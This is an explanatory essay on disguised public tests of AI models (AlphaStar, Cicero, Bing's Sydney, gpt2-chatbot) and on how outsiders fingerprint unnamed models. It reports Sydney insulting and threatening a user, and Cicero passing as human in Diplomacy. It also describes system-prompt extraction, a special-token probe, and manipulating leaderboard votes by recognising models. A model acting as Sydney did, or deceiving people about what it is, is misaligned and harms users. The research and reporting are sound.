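DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaStar* (2019), described the system as the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without any restrictions on the game. There were small exceptions. AlphaStar played on only four of the seven current maps because Blizzard had changed the selection shortly before the test, though human players could also exclude some maps. It faced only players who had opted in, but Vinyals and colleagues reported that most had.

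By then, the complaint about speed was much weaker. The final version averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute depending on the race, against 234 to 317 for human players, and its peaks were well below theirs. Korzekwa, who had found the January version too fast, looked at ladder replays and saw a peak of 380, which came outside combat. TLO, who was not an independent judge because he had advised the team and was an author of the paper, said that AlphaStar's control was excellent and precise but that a person could in theory match it.

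AlphaStar's precision was harder to judge. People select units by dragging a mouse and sometimes miss, whereas AlphaStar sent its orders directly to the game. Vinyals and colleagues conceded that it could select units more freely than people and aim more accurately at places outside its camera view, though less accurately at places inside it. They thought it made little use of these advantages because it had learned from human games.

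Critics also doubted that AlphaStar was winning by good decisions. Irpan (2019), in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, reported a rough consensus that AlphaStar had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game and won through very good mechanics. He was summarising other people's opinions and had not yet read the paper. An experiment by DeepMind suggests that extra speed, at least, was not an easy way to win. In a simplified setting with one map and only Protoss, the team trained versions of AlphaStar under different speed limits, and both lowering and raising the limit made it weaker. The team guessed that a faster AlphaStar spent its training refining small manoeuvres and learned fewer strategies. The experiment does not show how much AlphaStar owed to the accuracy of its actions.

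A more serious objection to anonymity is that opponents who thought AlphaStar was a person would have had no reason to target its particular faults, as they could have if they had known what it was. Dave Churchill, who studies StarCraft AI at Memorial University of Newfoundland, called AlphaStar the strongest system yet for any StarCraft game, but said it was not close to a world champion and was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen. MaNa could also still spot weaknesses. Daub noted that AlphaStar had lost to unconventional play and had trouble with flying units, which many ground units cannot attack.

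The forum poster who listed Mid's ratings argued that AlphaStar's figures were a peak and would fall quickly once people could study its games. DeepMind partly agreed. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that their conditions did not directly measure how far opponents could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Blind games were the right way to find out how AlphaStar would do against people playing normally, but because opponents didn't know who they were facing, the games were a poor test of how it would do against people who had prepared to beat it. Human professionals face prepared opponents all the time, because their rivals study them before tournaments.

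On 17 September, before the paper came out, Korzekwa estimated from replays, videos and players' reports that AlphaStar was winning most of its games against Grandmasters but would not be the favourite in a rematch with TLO. He urged caution about the ratings circulating on Reddit, and the suspected accounts' pages were blank by then. His estimate was still a good one. Based on DeepMind's final ratings and its figure for TLO, the rating formula gives AlphaStar an expected win rate against him of about 46% as Protoss, 31% as Terran and 19% as Zerg.

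## Which disguised tests went unnoticed?

In two tests in 2022, the public had neither a notice like Blizzard's, which gave StarCraft players a reason to look for AlphaStar, nor a winning streak like the one that gave Go players a reason to wonder about Master. Meta, the owner of Facebook, entered a program called Cicero in an online league for the board game Diplomacy, and none of its 82 human opponents exposed it. Microsoft offered a chatbot called Sydney to some users of its search engine Bing, and some of them received answers from an early version of GPT-4 months before OpenAI announced the model.

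### Cicero's forty games

In Diplomacy, seven players each command the armies and fleets of a European power, starting in 1901. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, making promises they are free to break, and then everyone submits orders simultaneously. A player can rarely advance without another's support, so much depends on negotiation. Earlier programs had either played a version without conversation or exchanged proposals in a fixed code.

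*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games in a league on the site webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play. The seven players in each game split a score of 100%, mostly according to how much of the map they hold at the end, so equal players would average about 14%. Cicero averaged 25.8% and its opponents 12.4%. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, and it won a 21-player tournament within the league.

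WebDiplomacy told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research and that they could play against programs in certain game modes, but nobody told Cicero's opponents that they were facing a program in these games. The site's operators, by contrast, had supplied Meta with records of past games, and Cicero connected through an interface that removed personal details from messages. When the research ended, Meta told all the participants, asked for consent to publish their conversations, and offered to put them in touch with the researchers.

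The team's reasons for not telling players about the program resembled DeepMind's. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, wrote that they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and that they expected people to treat a known program differently. They had evidence from an earlier experiment with the version of the game without conversation, in which several players said they had tried to identify the program in order to attack it, though they often failed.

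No message sent during Cicero's games indicated that a player thought Cicero was a machine. In a chat after a game, one player said they suspected that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but this did not lead the rest of the league to detect it. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that Cicero had passed as a human player. The messages alone don't quite prove that, because a player who became suspicious could have said nothing and quietly stopped cooperating. But announcing the suspicion would have been a good way to turn the other five players against Cicero, so the lack of such messages suggests that few players were suspicious.

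### Why Cicero passed as a person

Players had five minutes per round to negotiate with as many as six others, which left little time to puzzle over an odd remark. In an average game, Cicero sent about 130 messages and received about 160, and most of the published examples are a sentence or two long.

Experts checked messages that Cicero's language model wrote for 126 game situations and found that about 13% were inconsistent with the position on the board. Meta added filters that stopped 83% of nonsensical messages in a small test, but some mistakes still reached opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that these caused no alarm because players were in a hurry and people sometimes make similar mistakes. They thought that slower games, with longer and more detailed negotiations, would be harder for a program.

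Cicero also wrote like the people it was playing, because Meta had trained its language model on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 games on the same website. Its moves were fairly human too. To make Cicero stronger, Meta penalised the planning system during training for straying too far from human play. A program that learns only by playing against itself can develop habits that human players don't understand, which would leave it without allies in Diplomacy. Master didn't need anyone's cooperation in Go, so it could win with corner moves that looked absurd to professionals. Cicero had to seem reasonable to other players to win, so the training that made it good at the game also disguised it.

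Cicero's results were good but not suspicious. It came second in a league, whereas Master had won every game it finished. Players also had trouble connecting one game with another because the site hid usernames during play. Cicero played 40 games with six opponents each, so each of the 82 people met it about three times on average. StarCraft players had found AlphaStar by comparing the records of whole accounts, but each of Cicero's opponents had only a few short conversations with it and no reason to compare them with anyone else's.

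No public program could negotiate in ordinary English and hold its own against people, so anyone who had recognised Cicero as a machine would have come close to detecting a jump in AI capability. The wider public learned about Cicero when *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* appeared online on 22 November 2022, 95 days after the period of play began.

### A complaint about "Sidney"

Bing's users knew that Sydney was a Microsoft chatbot, but Microsoft did not tell them which model wrote its answers. Sydney was therefore only partly an anonymous public test.

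Microsoft launched its new Bing, with a chatbot built in, on 7 February 2023. Within days, users reported that the chatbot argued with them, insulted them and sometimes called itself Sydney. The company then said that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. According to MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023), public tests inside Bing began in a few countries in 2021.

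Some of those early users had complained. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot "Sidney" was misbehaving. It had become rude after Gupta compared it unfavourably with a robot named Sophia. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), when Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen and added "You are irrelevant and doomed". Gupta also reported wrong answers about Twitter's new chief executive, Elon Musk, which The Decoder attributed to out-of-date training data.

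Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Semafor reported that the support agent who replied on the forum wasn't sure what the post was about and asked whether it concerned Bing.

The post had been public for almost three months when Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data-mapping company Nomic, drew attention to it on Mastodon on 20 February 2023. By then the new Bing had made the same behaviour famous. A Twitter user passed it on, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote about it the next day. Marcus first thought it must be a hoax, because he could not believe that Microsoft had seen such behaviour in November and gone ahead anyway.

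Mollman could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were genuine, and Microsoft would not comment on them. The post's date is a good reason to believe them. Willison (2023) pointed out in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* that the post went up a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A hoaxer would have had to guess both the codename and the kind of arguing that Bing's users would report in February.

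Microsoft had missed the complaints as well. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of its web services, wrote in February that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". He later admitted that his team had overlooked some cases.

### Which model did the 2022 testers have?

On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on an early version of it. GeekWire noted that people had largely assumed this already. Outsiders could therefore make a good guess about the model once the product was famous and Microsoft was advertising it as a big advance. But the confirmation covered only people who had used the new Bing "in the last five weeks", so it did not establish which model Gupta's chatbot had used.

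In June 2024, the New York Times published an account from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI (Roose, 2024). He said Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said Microsoft had not waited for approval from the deployment safety board, a joint body of the two companies that was supposed to review new models before release.

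Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article came out, he reversed his denial and said Bing had run "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. Microsoft uses "flight" to mean a trial with a limited group of users.

Later accounts can mislead about this. NZ Herald reprinted the article with the denial. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* places Microsoft's admission after a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, although Roose's updated article had already included the admission.

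So some people in India received answers from an early GPT-4 in 2022, but it is unknown whether Gupta was one of them. It is possible, since OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August, and the resemblance between the November and February replies is some evidence for it. But Microsoft could have given different models the same instructions about how to behave, which might have made their personalities similar. The mistakes about Musk don't identify the model, because any model trained before he took over Twitter in October 2022 could have made them. Microsoft described its trial as small and said that it only "mixed in" the model's results, so even a user in the trial may have received some answers from an older system.

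Press reports in February 2023 often ignored this uncertainty. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* treated the November chatbot as the one Microsoft had just launched. The two shared a codename and some problems in their responses, but these similarities are not enough to identify the model. Microsoft's statement about "earlier models" was unhelpful in the opposite way, because it did not indicate that GPT-4 had been involved in any of the Indian tests.

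Outsiders could hardly have confirmed in 2022 that the model was GPT-4. Even some OpenAI employees believed this but did not know it for certain, according to Kokotajlo. Microsoft's spokesman got it wrong a year and a half later.

### How people can record an advance and miss it

If Gupta was talking to GPT-4, Gupta's complaint about the chatbot's rudeness was one of the first public records of the model. An expert could have noticed that the chatbot kept up an argument, stayed on the subject and answered Gupta's particular threats. But a customer insulted by a search engine's chatbot wants it fixed, and has no reason to ask whether an older model could have been so fluent. Few people had a good chatbot to compare it with, either, until ChatGPT came out the following week.

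An expert who had found the post would have seen only one conversation, which was chosen because it went badly. The expert might reasonably have suspected that Microsoft was testing a new model. But one conversation could not have shown how much better the model was than public ones, especially since rudeness is a poor measure of ability.

Whether readers of a report recognized the test depended on what they already knew. Kokotajlo said that the safety board learned of the Indian tests through a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users. People who knew that GPT-4 existed and that Microsoft had access to it could recognize an unapproved test from such reports. The support agent read a similar report and could not tell which product it was about. Outsiders had enough context to see why Gupta's post mattered only after the February launch, and by then they were looking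 for the origins of a scandal.

Conversations with Cicero were even less useful to outsiders. Each was a private exchange with one human player, who had no reason to publish it. Meta had all 5,277 messages that Cicero sent, while Cicero's average opponent had seen a few dozen.

### The tests missing from the list

Master, AlphaStar and gpt2-chatbot are well known partly because people noticed them, so they are a poor sample for judging how often people notice disguised tests. If developers run ten such tests and outsiders notice four, the true detection rate is 40%. Someone who studies only the four noticed tests would calculate a rate of 100%.

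Disclosure by developers reduces the error but may not remove it. If they later reveal two of the six tests that everyone missed, the list grows to six cases and the apparent rate falls to 67%. It reaches the true figure only if they reveal all six. Developers have little reason to do that, especially if a model did badly and they never released it. Meta revealed Cicero's games because they were the main evidence for a paper in *Science*. Microsoft admitted to using GPT-4 in India only after a former OpenAI employee spoke to a newspaper.

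The same selection makes outsiders look more perceptive than they are, because Master's winning streak and Blizzard's notice made those two tests unusually easy to spot. A program that wins only a little more often than a good human, on a server where nobody expects it, is much harder to notice.

Disguised tests are easier to recognize on Chatbot Arena and OpenRouter, because users there expect unreleased models. They probably go unnoticed most often in ordinary products. A company can give a new model to a small share of its users under the product's usual name, and those users will notice at most that the answers have changed.

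Cicero and Sydney show that some disguised tests went unnoticed. Nobody outside the companies can say what share did, because they don't know how many other tests there were. Evidence for the known cases can also disappear. Microsoft has since taken down the forum where Gupta complained, and Willison now links to an archived copy of the post.

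## How was gpt2-chatbot traced to OpenAI?

Gpt2-chatbot was easier to spot than Cicero or Sydney. Its name appeared without any documentation in the menu of Chatbot Arena, a site where people looked for new models. Early reports appeared on the message board 4chan, and word spread more widely on Sunday, 28 April 2024, according to *Mysterious “gpt2-chatbot” AI model appears suddenly, confuses experts* (2024), Creative Collaboration's copy of an Ars Technica article. Axios' *Magical mystery chatbot is likely from OpenAI* (2024) put the model's arrival a few days earlier.

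On Monday, LMSYS wrote on X that it tested new models for several developers and would not list them on its leaderboard until they were public, Gizmodo reported in *Powerful New Chatbot Disappears as Mysteriously as It Arrived*. That evening Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "i do have a soft spot for gpt2". He had first written "GPT-2", the name of a 2019 OpenAI model, then edited the post to match the mystery model's name.

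LMSYS took the model offline on Tuesday, 30 April, blaming unexpectedly high traffic. VentureBeat's *Mysterious gpt2-chatbot AI model baffles experts* carried a statement from LMSYS, which confirmed that gpt2-chatbot was one of the unreleased models it was testing for developers but did not say whose it was. On 1 May, Altman told an audience at Harvard that the model was not GPT-4.5, but he did not say whether it was OpenAI's.

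On Sunday, 5 May, Altman posted the words "im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". Gizmodo's *Powerful New Chatbot Mysteriously Returns in the Middle of the Night* reported that a model with that name appeared on the site the next night, along with another called "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". Visitors could no longer choose the models from the menu and encountered them only at random in blind comparisons. By 7 May an error message had revealed a link to OpenAI's platform. On 13 May OpenAI announced GPT-4o, and its employee William Fedus wrote that the company had been testing "a version" of it as im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot. He named only one of the three models, but people generally believe the other two were also versions of GPT-4o.

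Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4o, and the episode now matters as a record of what outsiders could infer.

### The clues, from weakest to strongest

Gpt2-chatbot's responses identified OpenAI as its maker. A language model generates a likely answer to such questions from its training text and any instructions it has been given, not from a record of its origin. Andrew Gao, a Stanford student who followed the case closely, called the claim "a weak signal" because many models have been trained on conversations with OpenAI's chatbots and therefore give the same answer.

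Evidence points to OpenAI only to the extent that an OpenAI model is more likely than other models to produce it. For example, if every OpenAI model would name OpenAI as its maker, but half of competitors' models would too, then a chatbot's naming OpenAI only doubles the odds that OpenAI made it.

Users also got the model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator places before each conversation. The version Willison published described the model as ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI and "based on the GPT-4 architecture". He warned that such instructions are written to influence a model's behaviour and need not be true. They are also easy to copy, and a post in *Mystery model popped up on lmsys gpt2-chatbot* (2024), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, repeats the whole text with the date changed to 8 May. The model described itself in the exact words of its instructions, so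 the two probably count as one piece of evidence. The instructions gave a knowledge cutoff of November 2023, but the eventual product, GPT-4o, launched with a cutoff of October 2023, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI’s new GPT-4o model beats Gemini and Claude to set new benchmarks*.

Some forum users found the model's style eerily similar to ChatGPT's, but Gao thought it had a different voice from OpenAI's models. One user tried to identify the model by a mistake it made. He asked it to rewrite a line of Python to print the beginning and end of a long text without repeating anything. The new code still printed characters 101 to 200 twice if the text was 300 characters long, and he said that GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's best public model, made a similar error. Another user in the thread *Mystery model popped up on lmsys gpt2-chatbot* then gave GPT-4 Turbo the same task and got a solution that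 dealt with the overlap. Chatbots' answers vary between attempts, so a mistake that two models share on one attempt each is poor evidence that the same company made them.

Willison also tested the model on obscure facts by asking who he was and who had spoken at past DjangoCon conferences. It seemed to invent less and give more specific details than earlier models. This might have indicated a large model with a lot of stored knowledge, and so a developer that could afford to build one. But the observation was uncertain, because Ars Technica's reporter, Benj Edwards, found several mistakes when he asked the model about himself, and some testers in The Decoder's *Is OpenAI testing GPT-4.5?* (2024) thought it invented more than GPT-4 Turbo did.

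The best technical clue in the model's output was how it handled special tokens, which developers reserve as control signals, for example to mark the end of a document. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2023) had found that such a marker could make GPT-4 go off topic. When he asked it about a tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, it started discussing obesity.

An anonymous analysis on the text-sharing site Rentry, quoted by FavTutor (2024), used the same weakness as a test. The analyst broke up OpenAI's end-of-text marker with @ signs and asked gpt2-chatbot to delete the signs, which required it to write the intact marker. A model that doesn't use that marker as a control signal can write it like any other string. Gpt2-chatbot either left it out or stopped mid-answer, as OpenAI's models did.

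This informal fingerprinting was better evidence than the model's descriptions of itself. A developer chooses a tokenizer before training begins, so training on GPT-4's answers would have given another company's model GPT-4's phrasing but not its tokenizer, though Tom's Guide's *What is GPT2?* (2024) suggested that such training could explain the quirks. There were still other explanations, since OpenAI publishes its tokenizers and a competitor could have used one. Gao also thought that someone could get similar results by fine-tuning GPT-4, or training it further on new examples.

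Few companies could have built such a model, which gave people another clue to its origin. *The gpt2-chatbot mystery* argued that it would be stranger if OpenAI had not made it, since some other organisation would then have matched GPT-4 seemingly out of nowhere. That is a good reason to suspect OpenAI first, but Google and Anthropic also had models of about that quality.

Altman's first post proved little, because he could have been enjoying a rumour about someone else's model. His second was much stronger evidence, because it used the name a day before the name appeared on the site. It is far more likely that he knew what was coming than that a competitor saw the post and named its model after it overnight. This was a hint from an insider, and users had not worked out who made the model by testing it.

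### Why the error message was different

The message was a "429" error, the standard code that a server returns when it receives too many requests. For commercial models, Chatbot Arena passed a visitor's request to the developer's service and displayed the response. If the service rejected the request, the visitor could see an error message generated by the service rather than by the model.

OpenAI's rate-limit errors are easy to recognise because, as examples in its *How to handle rate limits* show, they include the company's support address and a link to its developer platform. Willison reported that such a message from the anonymous model exposed details of that platform. The original gpt2-chatbot had been offline for a week by then, so the message presumably came from one of its successors.

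An error like this can be strong evidence even if it rarely appears. Suppose an OpenAI model has a one in ten chance of exposing such a message during a busy test, and another company's model has a one in ten thousand chance, because somebody would have to fake it. Seeing the message then makes the odds that the model is OpenAI's a thousand times higher. A developer trying to stay anonymous has good reason to remove such messages, as OpenRouter's staff did a year later before launching Quasar Alpha.

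The error message showed which service was running the model, not who had developed it. A version of GPT-4 that an outside company had fine-tuned on OpenAI's platform would have produced the same errors. But an outside customer was unlikely, because LMSYS had said that it was testing the model for a developer, Altman had known one of the names in advance, and the special tokens matched. Willison considered OpenAI's role confirmed six days before the company said so.

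The model's popularity may have helped to expose it. A server returns a 429 error only when requests exceed a limit, and the many people trying to find out who had made the model were adding to those requests.

### What the guesses got wrong

On 29 April, Willison's best guess was that the model was some kind of GPT-4.5, because he didn't think the improvement was large enough for a GPT-5. The Rentry analysis also settled on an early GPT-4.5, one of a line of incremental updates. Both correctly identified the developer but not the product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* describes a separate, later model, so Altman was right when he denied at Harvard that gpt2-chatbot was GPT-4.5. His denial did little to help identify the model, because it ruled out only a name, and a company can choose a model's name shortly before launch. Testers could not have learned from talking to the model that it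 would be GPT-4o.

The guess also left out much of what OpenAI promoted at the launch. GPT-4o could process speech and images as well as text, and OpenAI offered it to programmers at twice the speed and half the price of GPT-4 Turbo. Testers typing on a free website could not learn its price or hear its voice. Its speed during the test was, if anything, misleading, since one forum user thought it wrote about as fast as GPT-4 had a year earlier.

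Ars Technica concluded after a few tests that gpt2-chatbot probably wasn't GPT-5. People who expected GPT-5 were assuming that a mysterious model must be a new generation. Matt Shumer, head of the software company HyperWrite, thought the model was very good but wrote that "if this is gpt-4.5, I'm disappointed."

Some people took the name literally and guessed that OpenAI had retrained GPT-2, its 2019 model, on modern conversations or improved it with some new technique. One follower read Altman's missing hyphen as a sign that "gpt2" meant a second version of GPT. A week later, Gizmodo found that the most popular theory online was still that the chatbot was an old OpenAI model with an advanced architecture. The name was a poor basis for a theory because a developer can choose any codename for a disguised model. If Willison was right about the model's knowledge, that also made a small model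 from 2019 less likely.

Others proposed the wrong developer. Tom's Guide said a leading theory was that Elon Musk was testing the second version of his chatbot Grok, and Reddit users argued for Google and Anthropic. VentureBeat pointed out that "GPT" in the name did not prove the model came from OpenAI, because an independent researcher had released a model called GPT-4chan in 2022.

One member of *Mystery model popped up on lmsys gpt2-chatbot* put probabilities on the possible explanations:

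| Explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Something else, such as a new way of using search | 40% |
| A GPT-4.5 or later architecture | 15% |
| An incremental update to GPT-4 | 15% |
| A new version of Assistants, OpenAI's toolkit for building chatbots | 15% |
| A prank | 10% |
| GPT-2's architecture | 5% |

The user gave a combined 30% to an incremental update and a new architecture, the two options that best fit GPT-4o, but considered a search product most likely. Rumours that OpenAI was about to launch a search engine, and reports that the model could recall old and unimportant facts, probably encouraged this guess. The list shows how open the question still seemed to somebody who followed OpenAI closely.

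### Did users measure the advance?

First impressions varied. Willison found the answers "comparable to GPT-4 Turbo and in some cases better". Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, first put the model at roughly GPT-4's level, then wrote "Maybe better than GPT-4". Chase McCoy, an engineer at the coding company CodeGen, said that it beat GPT-4 and Claude Opus, Anthropic's best model, on all the coding prompts his company used to test new models. The Rentry analysis went furthest, comparing the improvement to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

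Many of the examples people shared were single successes. Gao reported that the model had solved an International Mathematical Olympiad problem on its first attempt, but solving one problem is weak evidence that a model can solve others, and it may have seen a published problem and its solution in training. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, found a logic puzzle that only this model could solve, and joked that the task was "completely useless". BGR's *An Unknown Gpt2-Chatbot Is Blowing Up On X* (2024) quotes another user, Siqi Chen, who called the model "mildly scary" after it solved a puzzle that the other models could not, though he doubted that it was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

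The model's failures were no more conclusive about its origin. Edwards was unimpressed by its dad jokes and by its answer to whether the color magenta would have its name if the town of Magenta didn't exist. A forum user who had seen little progress in coding asked whether AI was reaching a plateau.

Weights & Biases' *I Put gpt2-chatbot's Coding Skills to the Test* made a more orderly comparison by giving gpt2-chatbot and GPT-4 the same series of programming tasks. In one task, both added flames to the ball in a simple game, and gpt2-chatbot won because its ball bounced more realistically. The author picked the winner himself, knowing which model had written which game. Someone excited about a mystery model could easily favor it in close calls like this.

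Users had little chance to do better, since each could send gpt2-chatbot only eight messages a day, or 24 between Sunday and Tuesday. FavTutor also reported a limit of 1,000 messages an hour across all users, so together they could have sent tens of thousands in two days. That would have been enough for a serious test if they had agreed on the questions and hidden the models' names, but they posted whatever struck them instead.

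Chatbot Arena's blind votes were the obvious alternative source of evidence, but the public could not see the results. When Willison (2024) quoted LMSYS's policy on 30 April, it already allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously. Under the version that LMSYS updated a month later, only the developer received the rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes. There was no minimum number of votes, and a test ran until the rating stabilised or the developer withdrew the model. The site's 2026 rules also gave the rating only to the developer. When LMSYS published voting data, it labelled any model that had never been on the leaderboard "anonymous". LMArena later maintained in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025) that this policy had been public since 1 March 2024 and that the site had never published results for unreleased models.

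Willison knew about the policy and linked to it, but still found the lack of transparency "both entertaining and infuriating". Users couldn't find out what the model was or how much text it could handle at once. According to Landymore's *Mystery Deepens as Super Powerful AI Appears, Then Disappears*, Willison complained to Ars Technica that everyone was now running "non-scientific 'vibe checks' in parallel". LMSYS had told people that such tests took place, but the same policy also promised to make the selection of models public, which was hard to reconcile with testing a model whose origin only LMSYS and the developer knew.

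Secrecy also did little to make the first test fair, because anyone could choose gpt2-chatbot from the menu and judge it knowing that it was the mystery model everybody was talking about. The early May test was a better experiment because people could use the two successors only in blind comparisons. One forum user typically got one of them on the second or third try. Blind comparisons made it harder for individuals to study the models but gave LMSYS less biased votes.

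### The score OpenAI published and the score that lasted

The public first saw a rating on 13 May, when OpenAI was ready to announce the model and Fedus shared a chart of LMSYS ratings with im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot at the top. Its score was the highest anyone had documented on Chatbot Arena, according to a second Ars Technica article that Creative Collaboration copied. In *Update the graph to include gpt4-o*, jerpint asked the maker of a popular graph to add the new scores and was told that LMSYS had not yet put them on the leaderboard.

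GPT-4o's public score turned out lower than the one in the chart. In *List of fresh gpt-4o benchmarks, please add*, a user of OpenAI's forum described a "huge drop" from OpenAI's "rather excitable initial tweet". Such a drop is not a sign of cheating, because an early rating rests on fewer votes and has a wider margin of error, and a developer is most likely to publicise a score that happens to be high. The released model may also have been slightly different, since Fedus had said only that the company tested "a version" of GPT-4o.

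GPT-4o's lead over its competitors was smaller than a new generation would suggest. Google's latest Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to it on the public leaderboard soon after the launch, according to MSPoweruser's *Gemini 1.5 Pro/Advanced on-par with OpenAI's GPT-4o model, latest benchmark score reveals* (2024). Willison's cautious first impression, based on a small number of conversations, had been much more accurate than the comparison with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But readers in April had no way of knowing which of the many confident testers to believe.

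That August, OpenAI used the site in the same way. It tested a newer version of GPT-4o for a week as "anonymous-chatbot" and collected more than 11,000 votes, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024). The new version scored 1,314 points, 17 more than Google's best model. Under the Elo formula, a model with that lead should win about 52% of votes against Google's.

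By the end of 2024, the first GPT-4o was rated 1,285 and the November version 1,360, according to Coagulopath's *The Fate of GPT-4o*. Coagulopath took this to mean that people preferred the newer version 70% of the time, but a 75-point gap corresponds to about 61%. Coagulopath also argued that OpenAI had tuned the model to please voters without making it much more capable. Adjusting the ratings for the style of the answers lowered the November version's score by about 50 points, but it stayed in first place because other leading models lost points too.

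## How do outsiders identify the maker of an unnamed model, and how often are they right?

The people who disguise models know what outsiders will look for. OpenRouter's staff disguised Quasar Alpha's error messages and identifiers, and according to Roo Code, they also saw the way the model split text into tokens as a possible clue. Users who reverse-engineer AI services for fun had already worked out the distinctive format each major provider's models use to call outside tools. A developer has to hide all of these traits, and some are much harder to hide than others.

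### Judging by style

Most users start with a model's writing style, and they often disagree about who made it, as they did with gpt2-chatbot. Software is much better at identifying models. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek to tell which model had written each one. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time on new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. Much of the difference between the models was in how often they used particular words. But the classifier still worked after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the answers, so the models' answers also differ in content.

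Chatbot Arena depends on voters not knowing which model wrote each answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could identify the model behind a reply more than 95% of the time. They were concerned about cheating, since someone who recognises a model can vote for it whenever it appears. In an offline simulation of the site, roughly a thousand such votes were enough to alter the leaderboard.

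Code that models write may have a recognisable style too, which matters because developers offer many stealth models mainly for coding. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) analysed 33,580 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, for traits that distinguish AI coding agents from one another. But an agent is a model together with the software that runs it, so a trait that identifies the agent may come from the software, and the same stealth model could look different in two coding tools.

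A model's description of itself is weaker evidence of who made it than its writing style. When Reuters tested Hunter Alpha in March 2026, the model described itself as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese", according to TechCentral's *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026). The description was accurate, but it fitted DeepSeek, the popular guess, as well as it fitted Xiaomi, the real maker.

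### Counting tokens

Language model services usually charge by the token, so they report how many tokens each request used. Outsiders can use those counts to work out which tokenizer a model has. In *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026), a developer explained the method and tried it on a stealth model that had appeared on OpenRouter two days earlier.

Suppose one tokenizer has a single token for "elephant" and another splits the word into four. A tester sends "Hello" and gets a count of 2,014 tokens, nearly all of them from hidden instructions that the provider has added. If the tester then sends "Hello elephant", a count of 2,015 points to the first tokenizer and 2,018 to the second. The tester doesn't need to know the length of the hidden instructions, because subtracting one count from the other cancels it out.

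Many developers publish their tokenizers, so the tester can run the same strings through each of them on an ordinary computer and look for a match. The best strings are those that tokenizers treat differently, such as long numbers, emoji, web addresses and text in several alphabets. Control markers, known as special tokens, work even better because a tokenizer counts each of its own as one token but breaks those it doesn't have into ordinary pieces.

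The developer compared Pony Alpha with four public tokenizers on 17 strings. These were some of the results:

| String | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 15-digit number | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| "Hello world" in Russian | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| A short Chinese phrase | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Two control markers from GLM models | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
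| Three animal emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Matches on all 17 strings | – | 16 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

The totals make the wrong candidates look closer than they were, because six of the strings produced the same count with every tokenizer. On the other eleven, GLM-4 matched ten times, Qwen2.5 five times, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 four times each. The developer concluded that Pony Alpha was probably GLM-5, the forthcoming model in the GLM family from Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai.

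That was correct, but the token counts identified only a family of tokenizers, and a small update to GLM-4 would probably have given the same counts as GLM-5. The developer chose GLM-5 because people expected it that month and users were praising Pony Alpha's answers. He also took the one mismatch, on the emoji, as a sign of a slightly revised tokenizer and therefore of a newer model. This is plausible, but by that reasoning the emoji test would probably have supported his theory whether or not the counts matched.

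Developers rarely change tokenizers, because a new tokenizer requires training a new model. This makes a tokenizer test much harder to fool than a judgement of style. An instruction to write differently immediately changes a model's style but not its tokenizer. A platform could still defeat the test by withholding token counts or reporting counts from another tokenizer.

### Testing the answers statistically

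A tester can also ask questions chosen to tell models apart. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) looked for questions that different models answer differently but that one model answers in much the same way under different hidden instructions. They then trained a program to identify models from the answers. With as few as eight questions, it distinguished 42 versions of language models with over 95% accuracy. A user of a stealth model could easily send eight questions, even under a strict message limit.

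A harder problem is to decide whether two services are running exactly the same model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even identical models give different answers to the same question. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole sets of answers. They used a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

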